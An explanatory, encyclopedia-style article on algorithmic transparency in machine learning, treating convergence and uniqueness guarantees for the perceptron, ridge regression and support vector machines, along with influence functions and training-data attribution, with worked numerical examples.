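# Algorithmic transparency: what provable properties of a learning algorithm reveal about the model it produces

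## What it means for a learning algorithm to be transparent

In machine learning, algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure. A learning algorithm is transparent to the extent that people can prove things about the model it will produce, such as that training will arrive at a solution or that only one solution exists. They can prove these things before seeing any data and without looking inside a finished model. The term also has a separate meaning, the public disclosure of automated decision systems, as in the Association for Computing Machinery's "Principles for Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability", which *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023) cites.

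### Models, losses and training

A learning algorithm is a procedure for learning from data. PHG Foundation (2024), a British health-policy think tank, defines a model as what the algorithm produces when it runs on a set of training data. In everyday talk, people often don't distinguish between the two.

Take a model that predicts the price of a house (in hundreds of thousands of pounds) from its floor area (in hundreds of square metres) and its number of rooms. A linear model does this with a weighted sum:

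price = w₁ × area + w₂ × rooms + b

Area and rooms are the model's features. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are its parameters, the numbers that training sets.

A loss function gives each choice of parameters a single number that measures how badly the model's predictions miss the known answers in the training examples. For prices, the usual loss is the squared error, the average of (actual price − predicted price)² over all the houses. Training the model means looking for parameters that make the loss small.

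Gradient descent is the most common way to search for weights that give a low loss. It starts from arbitrary weights, computes the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. Each step applies the update w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. For a single house of area 2 and price 6, and a model with only the weight w₁, the loss is (6 − 2w₁)². Starting from w₁ = 0 with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent moves w₁ to 1.2, 1.92 and then about 2.35, and it approaches 3, where the loss is zero.

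That loss is a parabola with one lowest point, so little can go wrong if the steps are not too large. It is also convex, meaning that between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. Any local minimum of a convex loss, a point at least as low as everything near it, is also a global minimum, at least as low as every other point. Convexity does not determine how many minima there are. If the data list floor area twice, once in square metres and once in square feet, the model can shift weight from one column to the other without changing any prediction, so the loss has a flat trough of infinitely many equally good settings. A strictly convex loss has no such trough and therefore has at most one minimum.

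Regularisation is one way to remove the trough. It adds a penalty on the weights to the loss, usually based on a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. Common choices are the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, and the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values. With the Euclidean norm, the objective to minimise can be written L(w) + λ‖w‖², where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty favours small weights and, if L is convex, makes the objective strictly convex in w.

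Neural networks are harder to analyze because their loss is generally not a convex function of the weights. A network passes its inputs through several layers, each of which computes a batch of weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Swapping two units within a layer, along with the weights attached to them, gives a different setting of the weights that computes exactly the same function. This redundancy is harmless, but the loss may also have poor local minima, and two settings that fit the training data equally well can give different answers on other inputs.

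### Three levels of transparency

By the mid-2010s, researchers were calling many kinds of models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) tried to separate the ideas behind it. One was transparency, which meant understanding, in some sense, how a model works. He considered it at the level of the whole model, its parts, and the training algorithm.

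A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The house-price formula easily meets this standard, but a linear model with a hundred thousand features does not. Lipton argues that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree, which implies that size can matter more than the type of model.

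Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. Even a linear model can lack this property, because a weight may make sense only when read with the other weights. Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, in the section *Scope of Interpretability*, describes a house-price model that gives the number of rooms a negative weight. The model already includes floor area, and where buyers like big rooms, a flat with fewer rooms may be worth more than another of the same size.

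Lipton's third level of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, the shape of the error surface is understood, and we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. The only practical benefit he draws from this is some confidence that the model will behave properly in an online setting, where a program retrains it on new data.

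The benefit of algorithmic transparency is real but narrow. If a lender refits its credit model every night with a strictly convex loss, no fit can get stuck in a poor local minimum, and two engineers who fit the same records will get the same weights. But if the day's records are corrupt, the procedure will converge just as reliably to the one best model of the corrupt records. As the example of the floor area listed twice shows, uniqueness also depends on conditions, which Lipton's paragraph omits.

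Lipton writes that modern deep learning lacks this sort of transparency. The heuristic procedures that train neural networks are demonstrably powerful, but in 2016, when he was writing, researchers did not understand how they work and could not guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Theorists have since proved a fair amount about which solutions gradient descent reaches in certain networks. Lipton then remarks that humans exhibit none of these forms of transparency. People explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be distinct from the one that produced the decision. He seems to be cautioning against making transparency, at any level, a precondition for trusting a decision-maker.

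Lipton finds the popular view that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks "uncontroversial" with respect to algorithmic transparency. By other criteria, deep networks can be more interpretable. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a deep network's accuracy, and these features have no intuitive meaning. Choosing between the two therefore often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability.

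*The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an earlier essay by Lipton on KDnuggets, describes the idea slightly differently, as being able to reason about how the algorithm chose this model from all the possible models in its family. That might mean knowing conclusively whether the model is the best in its class, or knowing something beforehand about how well it will generalise to examples outside the training data. Lipton added that people outside machine-learning research typically don't mean this when they ask for interpretability, and instead want to know what is going on in the model.

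### A stronger claim

All of this concerns the reliability of a procedure. In *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, an overview in The Gradient that follows Lipton's categories, Owen Shen makes a much more ambitious claim about the model that training produces. If an algorithm only ever outputs sparse models (ones in which most weights are zero), or always converges to a specific type of solution, he writes, the resulting model "can be more amenable to analysis".

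Shen gives two examples. The hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap, has a unique solution. The perceptron, an early linear classifier, will find weights that make no errors on the training data whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes, though the weights may differ between runs. Shen does not show that anyone found the resulting models easier to analyse. The perceptron is also a strange choice, because once training is over, a proof that it will make no training errors adds little to a count of those errors.

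He notes only that in deep learning many other configurations of weights will perform comparably, so nothing corresponds directly to a unique set of weights for the task. In an earlier draft he said he was not very familiar with results of this kind for deep learning, and he leaves a full overview of them outside the scope of the published essay.

Shen also observes, in some tension with his own claim, that most machine-learning models fit the description "it finds parameters which satisfy certain constraints", which he calls too broad to be actionable. By contrast, k-nearest neighbours, a method that stores the training examples and labels a new case by the stored cases most like it, has an informative one-line summary. A true statement about what an algorithm does may therefore be too general to help an analyst, and a theorem can be too general in the same way.

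### How the meaning drifted

In the surveys that followed, k-nearest neighbours became a standard example of algorithmic transparency, but by then the term referred to how a model makes a prediction rather than how training produces the model. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, describe it as the user's ability to understand the process by which the model produces any given output from its input. They also require that mathematical analysis be able to explore the model fully. Their illustration, however, still concerns training. They count a linear model as transparent because a user can reason about its error surface, but not a deep network, because heuristic optimisation can only approximate a solution. The error surface is part of training and plays no role in computing a prediction,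 such as a price from a floor area.

It also nests the levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. This nesting doesn't hold under Lipton's definitions. For example, anyone can follow a decision tree of four questions by hand, but if a greedy procedure grew the tree by picking whichever question looked best at each step, there may be no proof that it is the best tree of its size or even close to the best.

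Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, adopt the shifted definition and give k-nearest neighbours as their example. In their comparison of model types, they treat support vector machines as opaque and mark them "Not applicable" at all three levels of transparency, including algorithmic transparency. Shen, writing at about the same time, gives support vector machines as the first example of an algorithm with a helpful guarantee.

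The confusion has spread to applied fields. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) repeats both the shifted definition and the nesting. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on hand-gesture recognition, defines algorithmic transparency broadly enough to cover the generation of either model parameters or predictions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates sixteen interpretable methods across 216 datasets and labels each method with its primary kind of transparency. It lists naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and k-nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency, but puts a method that searches for provably optimal decision trees under simulatability.

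In *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) still use "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the training process and its dynamics, and they count the lack of a unique solution against deep models. Molnar's definition requires knowledge only of the algorithm, not of the data or the learned model. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024) uses the term in a more remote, formal sense, in which an implementation is transparent if the computing model it runs on does not alter the algorithm's result. The meaning of simulatability has also changed. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations, which is very different from working through the calculations oneself.

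Lipton's remark about end users may explain the drift, since several of these surveys address practitioners, who ask how the model got its answer. Shen's claim, however, should be read in the older sense, because in the newer one it is close to a tautology, since any model that mathematical analysis can fully explore is amenable to analysis.

### Five kinds of guarantee

Proofs about learning algorithms differ in what they establish, and so in what they could be good for.

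| Guarantee | Content | What it could let an analyst do |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Training reaches a solution of a stated kind | Treat a failed fit as a sign of a bug or a broken assumption, not of bad luck |
| Uniqueness | Only one solution exists, so the data and settings fix the model | Trace any difference between two fitted models to their data or settings |
| Characterisation | Of the many solutions that fit the data, training reaches a particular one | Study the equations of that solution in place of the training run |
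| Structural | The model has a stated form, such as few nonzero weights | Confine inspection to the parts that remain |
| Recovery | Under stated assumptions, the learned structure is the one that generated the data | Read the model as evidence about the world |

Lipton's argument depends on both convergence and uniqueness. The perceptron has only convergence. The support vector machine adds characterisation, and an algorithm that outputs only sparse models has a structural guarantee. Recovery is the most demanding of the five properties because it requires assumptions about the source of the data as well as the algorithm.

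Explaining a model's behaviour from its training procedure takes three steps: from the procedure to a solution, from the solution to its structure, and from that structure to what the model does with new inputs. A theorem about a learning algorithm may cover only some of these steps, leaving the analyst to take the rest by other means. In the 2018 magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines training images in which only basketballs are orange. A classifier trained on them could label everything orange a basketball and still score well on held-out images. If the classifier is linear and its loss is strictly convex, with a minimum that gradient descent provably reaches, the proof covers the first step completely, because it shows that there is one best set of weights and that training finds it. Someone still has to examine the weights to discover that colour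 decides the label, and then work out or test what those weights do with an object that wasn't in the training data, such as a pumpkin.

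## Convergence to a single solution: linear models and the perceptron

Even when the perceptron is guaranteed to converge, its final boundary depends on the order of the training examples. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights, has exactly one solution, so an analyst can work out what each training example contributed to it.

### The perceptron's mistake bound

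The perceptron sorts examples into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of a weighted sum w · x, where w is the list of weights and x is the list of an example's feature values. It starts with all weights at zero and takes the examples one at a time. It changes the weights only if the sign is wrong or the sum is zero. In those cases it adds yx to the weights, which pushes the sum for that example towards the correct sign.

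In 1962 the mathematician Albert Novikoff proved that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes on linearly separable data, however many passes it makes. Here R is the largest norm of any training example, and γ is the margin with which some weight vector v separates the classes, so that y(v · x)/‖v‖ ≥ γ for every example.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, prove this in a few lines by bounding the length of w after M mistakes from below and above.

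- Each mistake adds yx to w, which moves w at least γ further in the direction of v. After M mistakes w is therefore at least Mγ long.
- Each mistake changes the squared length from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + 2y(w · x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is never positive, because the perceptron updates only when the sign is wrong or the sum is zero. The squared length therefore grows by at most R² each time, and w is at most R√M long.

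Together these give Mγ ≤ R√M, and so M ≤ (R/γ)².

The number of features does not appear in the bound. The bound also implies that repeated passes over the same dataset must end in a separating boundary, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. But an analyst rarely knows γ beforehand. If the perceptron is still making mistakes after a thousand passes, there may be no linear boundary that separates the classes, or there may be one with a very small margin, and the theorem can't be used to determine which. Mohri and Rostamizadeh also give bounds for classes that overlap, but these grow with the errors of the best available boundary. Those errors accumulate with every pass, so the bounds don't guarantee that the updates will ever stop.

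The theorem also doesn't determine which boundary the perceptron will find. Suppose there are two training examples, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −2) with label −1. R² is 5 and the widest possible margin has γ² = 4.5, so the bound is about 1.1 and the perceptron can make at most one mistake. If (2, 1) comes first, the perceptron makes its mistake on that example and ends with the weights (2, 1). If (−1, −2) comes first, it ends with (1, 2). Both results classify the training data perfectly, but they classify a new example at (1, −1) differently, because the weighted sums are 1 and −1. A max-margin classifier would have weights in the direction (1, 1) for either order.

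### Ridge regression and two identical features

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

with λ > 0. The penalty makes this objective strictly convex, and setting its gradient to zero gives the one minimum in closed form:

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is the table of feature values, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, y is the list of known answers, and I is the identity matrix. The term λI ensures that the inverse always exists, even when there are more features than examples.

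Suppose again that a table lists one feature twice, but now in the same units, and that the right answer is always twice the feature's value. Every pair of weights that sums to 2, such as (2, 0), (1, 1) or (−5, 7), minimizes the least-squares loss when there is no penalty. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent converges to the solution nearest its starting point (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*). From (0, 0) it goes to (1, 1), and from (3, 0) it goes to (2.5, −0.5). If a random seed sets the starting weights, two engineers with the same data can get coefficients with different signs.

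Ridge removes this dependence on the seed. If S is the sum of the feature's squared values, both weights equal 2S/(2S + λ). With S = 10 and λ = 1, each weight is about 0.95, and as λ shrinks towards zero the weights approach (1, 1). This pair has the smallest norm of all those that fit. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes that a vanishing ridge penalty always leads to the minimum-norm solution.

The model is now unique, but the equal split comes from the penalty, since (2, 0) fits the data just as well. The split also depends on the units. If someone doubles every number in the second column, a vanishing penalty gives the weights 0.4 and 0.8. The second column then accounts for 1.6 of the total slope of 2, four times as much as the first, although the two columns carry the same information and the predictions haven't changed. Ridge coefficients therefore don't measure how much each feature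 matters here. A unique minimum can also be only slightly better than other solutions. In the original units with λ = 0.01, the objective at (2, 0) is only 0.02 higher than at (1, 1), so the near-optimal set remains wide.

### Removing a training example

The model that a perceptron would have learned without a given training example depends on the order of the data, so it is undefined until that order is fixed. Ridge regression determines this model uniquely, and if the penalty is fixed, we can compute it without a second fit.

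Let eᵢ be the residual of example i, its known answer minus the model's prediction. Its leverage is hᵢᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ, the amount by which the model's prediction for the example moves when its own answer moves by one unit. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the formulas for the model fitted without example i:

leave-one-out residual = eᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

leave-one-out weights = ŵ − (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ eᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

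*Ridge Regularization* derives the residual formula by first fitting the model without example i and writing y* for its prediction at xᵢ. It then puts the example back with y* in place of the real answer. The leave-one-out model fits this altered example perfectly, so adding it doesn't move the minimum. The full ridge fit to the altered data must therefore also predict y* at xᵢ. Ridge predictions are linear in the answers, so changing yᵢ to y* lowers the original prediction ŷᵢ by hᵢᵢ(yᵢ − y*). Hence y* = ŷᵢ − hᵢᵢ(yᵢ − y*), and rearranging gives the formula. The argument requires a unique minimum, because otherwise the refit could land on a different one.

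Three houses are enough to check the leave-one-out formula. Their areas are 1, 2 and 2 (in hundreds of square metres), their prices are 2, 6 and 4 (in hundreds of thousands of pounds), and the model has one weight, no constant and λ = 1. The ridge weight is 22/10 = 2.2. The third house has a residual of 4 − 4.4 = −0.4 and a leverage of 4/10, so the formula gives a leave-one-out residual of −0.4/0.6, or about −0.67. Refitting without that house gives a weight of 14/6, about 2.33, and a predicted price of about 4.67, which is too high by exactly 0.4/0.6.

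The formula can expose examples that checking ordinary residuals would miss. With a leverage of 0.95, a residual of 0.1 becomes a leave-one-out residual of 2. The model fits such an example well mainly because the example had a large influence on the fit. Summing the squared leave-one-out residuals also gives a full cross-validation score, which measures the error on each example using a model trained without it. Computing this score requires fitting the model only once.

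The identity is exact for any set of feature values, and *Designing for Prediction* (2026) notes that it needs no prior assumption about the true coefficients. If the model has an unpenalized constant term, the formula needs a correction. When each feature is measured from its average, as in *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022), the denominator becomes 1 − hᵢᵢ − 1/n for n examples. The penalty must also stay fixed. Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation on the same data, and *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) studies how one example can affect that choice. If removing a house also changes λ, the formula captures only part of the change.

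### Influence functions

Most other losses have no exact formula of this kind, but there is a good approximation if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive amount in every direction. Statisticians have used this approximation, called influence functions, since the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into machine learning.

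Their method gives one training example z slightly more weight in the average loss and asks how fast the minimum moves. At the minimum the gradient is zero, and it must be zero again after the change, which determines the rate of movement. Removing the example altogether means lowering its weight by 1/n, so

change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, ŵ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures its curvature. The gradient ∇L(z, ŵ) gives the direction and strength with which the example pulls on the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. Multiplying that change by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the effect on that case. Strong convexity ensures that H has an inverse.

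For ridge with a fixed penalty, this estimate is the exact formula without the division by 1 − hᵢᵢ. In the three-house example, it predicts that removing the third house raises the weight by 0.08, but the true rise is 0.13. With thousands of examples, most leverages are tiny, so the difference hardly matters. Koh and Liang tested the approximation with logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn, retraining each time, and the predicted changes in a test image's loss closely matched the real ones.

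Koh and Liang also used influences to find a fault that was not apparent from the coefficients. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients, each with 127 features, to predict readmission to hospital. The data originally included 24 children, 3 of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 who were not, leaving 3 readmitted children out of 4, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. The weight on the feature marking a patient as a child did not stand out, because 14 other features had larger weights. But when they computed influences on the prediction for a randomly chosen misclassified child, the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

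This is good evidence that a guarantee about training can help someone diagnose a model, but it is a single case, and Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves. An analyst who already suspected a problem with children could also have found it by counting the children in the training data. In a less tailored test on spam filtering, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the training emails. Checking emails in order of influence repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that the model fitted worst.

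### When the loss is not convex

The assumptions do not hold for neural networks. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small image network with about 2,600 parameters, but later work showed this result was not typical.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, used rank correlation to compare influence estimates with the results of retraining. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay (the ridge penalty), the correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse until they added a small correction, and the correlation fell to 0.508.

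Adding a weight-decay penalty did not reliably make the theory hold for their larger networks. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, a small network scored 0.87 and the 50-layer ResNet-50 scored 0.22, both with weight decay. On small colour photographs, the 18-layer ResNet-18 scored higher without weight decay (0.69) than with it (0.42). A ridge penalty of any strength makes a linear model's squared error strictly convex, but a network's loss can still have many minima with the penalty added.

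On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. This result is hard to interpret because the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes with nothing removed, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also examined the validation procedures and considered the reason for the fragility still unclear.

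Bae and colleagues offer the most convincing explanation. They split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts, three of which dominated. First, retraining usually starts from new random weights, whereas an influence function describes a small move from the trained ones. Second, the correction that makes the Hessian invertible also keeps the weights close to where they were. Third, most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining mixes the effects of removing the example and of training for longer. The other two parts, the true approximation errors, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

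On this account, influence functions accurately estimate how the trained network would change if an example were removed and its predictions had to stay close to what they were. Bae and colleagues argue that this is useful for finding mislabelled data, which seems right. But it is not an estimate of what the network would have been if trained without the example from the start. With a strongly convex loss, retraining from the old weights and retraining from scratch lead to the same solution, so the distinction hardly arises.

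### Attribution by replaying the training run

If the same data can produce different networks, nobody can predict from the data alone which one a particular run will produce. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore fixed the random seed and the data order, so that only the data could change the result. Their method works backwards through every training step to compute exactly how a test loss changes with the weight on each training example.

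To test it, they removed random subsets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The earlier methods were designed to predict the average over many seeds, so the difference in target may explain some of the gap.

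Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) got similar results with their own implementation in *Bergson*, a software library from the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets, and measured the rank correlation over 50 test items.

| Method | What it computes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact derivatives through the whole training run | 0.983 |
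| SOURCE | Approximate derivatives through a few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at the final weights, with approximate curvature | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function at the final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

High accuracy is therefore possible without convexity, but in practice MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as a training run for each test example, while logistic regression needs one fit and some linear algebra. MAGIC also requires that small changes in the data change the trained model smoothly, which isn't true of many standard set-ups. Training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point can help, but then MAGIC can't measure the effect of the data used in those steps. Its accuracy also falls as the share of data removed grows towards 20%. Each result applies to one random seed, so a claim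 about the training procedure in general requires averaging over several.

Many language models are published with only their final weights, so outsiders can apply MAGIC to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training. Quirke and colleagues did this with a seven-billion-parameter model and text related to biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest attribution scores raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

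All these methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example where this must fail. Suppose a model shows some behaviour only if its training data include group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. Removing any one group from the full data changes nothing, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. But removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour. The rank correlations in the table come from random subsets, which may rarely leave out all the examples that can substitute for each other, so a score of 0.98 does not rule out such failures.

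### A coefficient that changes sign

The solution is unique only for a given choice of features. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can be fragile with respect to that choice. His example is the association between vaccination and flu risk, which might be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 frail people and 200 of 1,000 healthy people are vaccinated. Flu infects 20% of the vaccinated frail, 25% of the unvaccinated frail, 5% of the vaccinated healthy and 10% of the unvaccinated healthy. In both groups, vaccinated people have a risk five percentage points lower. But 170 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 130 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are frail. A least-squares model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight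 of +0.04. Adding frailty as a second feature changes that weight to −0.05.

Each model is the unique minimum of its loss, so any seed would lead to the same coefficients. Leave-one-out formulas wouldn't reveal the problem either, because no single person among the 2,000 has enough leverage to turn +0.04 negative. To know that the first model lacks a feature, the analyst has to know something about who gets vaccinated.

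## Support vector machines and the largest margin

If one linear boundary can separate two classes, so can infinitely many others. The perceptron stops at the first one its updates reach. A support vector machine finds the unique boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. Vapnik solved the separable case in the 1960s, and *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to classes that overlap.

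### The hard-margin problem

A linear classifier computes the score w · x + b and predicts +1 or −1 from its sign. The boundary is where the score is zero. An example xᵢ with label yᵢ lies at a signed distance yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)/‖w‖ from the boundary, which is negative if the example is on the wrong side. The margin is the smallest of these distances.

Doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves the boundary where it was, so we can choose the scale. It is convenient to give the closest examples a score of exactly +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and maximising it means making ‖w‖ as small as possible:

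minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

Squaring and halving the norm makes the derivatives simpler and doesn't change the answer.

The solution is unique. Lecture notes from the National University of Singapore show this for the weight vector by supposing that two different weight vectors both solve the problem. They must have the same length, or the longer one would not be a solution. Their average also satisfies every constraint (if we average the two constants as well), but it is shorter than either vector, so neither was a solution. The constant b is also unique, because at the solution both classes must have an example at the minimum distance. Otherwise, we could shift the boundary towards the class whose examples all lie beyond that distance and then shrink w.

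Suppose there are two positive examples, (2, 0) and (3, 1), and two negative ones, (0, 0) and (−1, 1). The solution is w = (1, 0) and b = −1, which gives them scores of 1, 2, −1 and −2. The boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1, and the margin is 1. In this example we can see that no larger margin is possible, because (2, 0) and (0, 0) are only 2 apart and a boundary between them can't be more than 1 away from both.

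### The dual and the support vectors

With thousands of examples and hundreds of features, nobody can check the answer by eye. The usual approach is to give each example a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 and combine the objective and the constraints in one expression:

½‖w‖² − Σᵢ αᵢ[yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) − 1]

Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and doing the same for b gives Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Substituting these back leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, called the dual:

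maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ) subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0

Because the original problem is convex, a candidate w, b and α is optimal exactly when it meets the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

- yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 and αᵢ ≥ 0 for every example
- w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0
- αᵢ[yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) − 1] = 0 for every example

By the last condition, an example can have a nonzero dual weight αᵢ only if it lies on the edge of the margin. The examples with nonzero weights are the support vectors, and all the others contribute nothing to the sum for w.

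In the four-point data, the support vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 0), each with a dual weight of ½, so w = ½(2, 0) − ½(0, 0) = (1, 0). The dual objective is ½ + ½ − ½ = ½, which equals ½‖w‖². This equality proves that w is optimal, because no permissible dual weights can give a value above ½‖w‖² for any w that separates the data. An auditor given the data, the weights and the dual weights can therefore verify that no wider margin exists, without rerunning the training or trusting the software that did it.

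The KKT conditions also determine which changes to the data can change the boundary. If (3, 1) moves slightly, or even to (2.5, 40), the same w, b and dual weights still satisfy every condition, so the boundary does not change. Only moving the point to the left of x₁ = 2 could change it. Deleting both (3, 1) and (−1, 1) would also leave the boundary the same. In general, removing any number of examples that are not support vectors leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas the influence estimates for neural networks can fail when several examples are removed at once.

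Adding a positive example at (1, 0) changes the solution to w = (2, 0) with b = −1, which moves the boundary from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 0.5 and halves the margin. The support vectors are now (1, 0) and (0, 0), with dual weights of 2 each. If the new example were mislabelled, this one error would have moved the whole boundary, but it would also be one of just two support vectors to check.

The list of support vectors is not always unique, even though the boundary is. If the positive examples are at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the negative ones are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the boundary is the line x₁ = 0. A solver can build it from the upper pair with dual weights of ½, from the lower pair with the same weights, or from all four with weights of ¼. Cortes and Vapnik mention this in a footnote, and Abe, in *Analysis of Support Vector Machines*, describes the same situation as one with several irreducible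 sets of support vectors. Two analysts with the same data could therefore correctly name entirely different examples as the ones that "decided" the boundary.

Course notes from the University of Rochester avoid this ambiguity by defining essential support vectors as those whose removal would change the classifier. None of the four corners is essential, since removing any one leaves the boundary unchanged. An analyst who wants to know which records the model depends on needs to identify the essential support vectors rather than rely on the solver's list.

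### Classes that overlap

In most real data no boundary separates the classes perfectly. Finding the boundary with the fewest training errors is, in general, NP-complete, so there is no known efficient algorithm that always does it. Cortes and Vapnik penalised the size of the violations instead. In the form that became standard, every example has a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which it falls short of the required score:

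minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

The soft margin allows violations, with a penalty set by a constant C > 0 that the analyst chooses. The dual is the same as before except that no dual weight can exceed C. Every example inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary is a support vector with a weight of exactly C, so the support vectors include all the cases that the model fits badly. In one experiment on handwritten digits, one type of classifier made only four training errors in total, and Cortes and Vapnik printed all four images in their paper.

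The soft margin slightly weakens the uniqueness guarantee. Burges and Crisp, in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, proved that w is always unique but b may not be. In the five-point example above, with C = 1, w is (1, 0) and b can be anything from −1 to 0. As b varies, the slacks of (1, 0) and (0, 0) change by equal and opposite amounts, so their total stays at 1. The boundary can lie anywhere from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 1, so two programs could both find an exact optimum yet classify a new case at (0.5, 0) differently.

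Such ties are rare. Burges and Crisp showed that they can happen only if every support vector has reached its maximum weight. When C is the same for all examples, the two classes must also have the same number of support vectors. An analyst can check both conditions in seconds. The choice of C matters more in practice, because each value gives a different model and the theorem doesn't determine which value to use.

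### A bound on the error

The number of support vectors also limits how often the classifier will be wrong on new cases. Worrell, in *Margin Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford, gives a short proof. If an example is not a support vector, leaving it out of the training data doesn't change the classifier, which still gets it right. The number of leave-one-out errors is therefore at most the number of support vectors. Each left-out example is also a fair test, since the classifier never saw it, so the average leave-one-out error over random samples of m + 1 examples equals the average error on new cases after training on m. Hence

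expected error ≤ expected number of support vectors / (m + 1)

The number of features doesn't appear in the bound. Computing the bound requires no retraining and takes even less computation than the leave-one-out formula for ridge regression, though that formula gives exact residuals rather than a bound.

The bound can be very loose. Two of the four points in the example are support vectors, so the bound allows a leave-one-out error of up to 50%, but the actual error is zero. If we remove (2, 0) and retrain, the new classifier has w = (0.6, 0.2) and b = −1 and gives (2, 0) a score of 0.2, which has the correct sign. The classifier trained without (0, 0) also classifies that point correctly.

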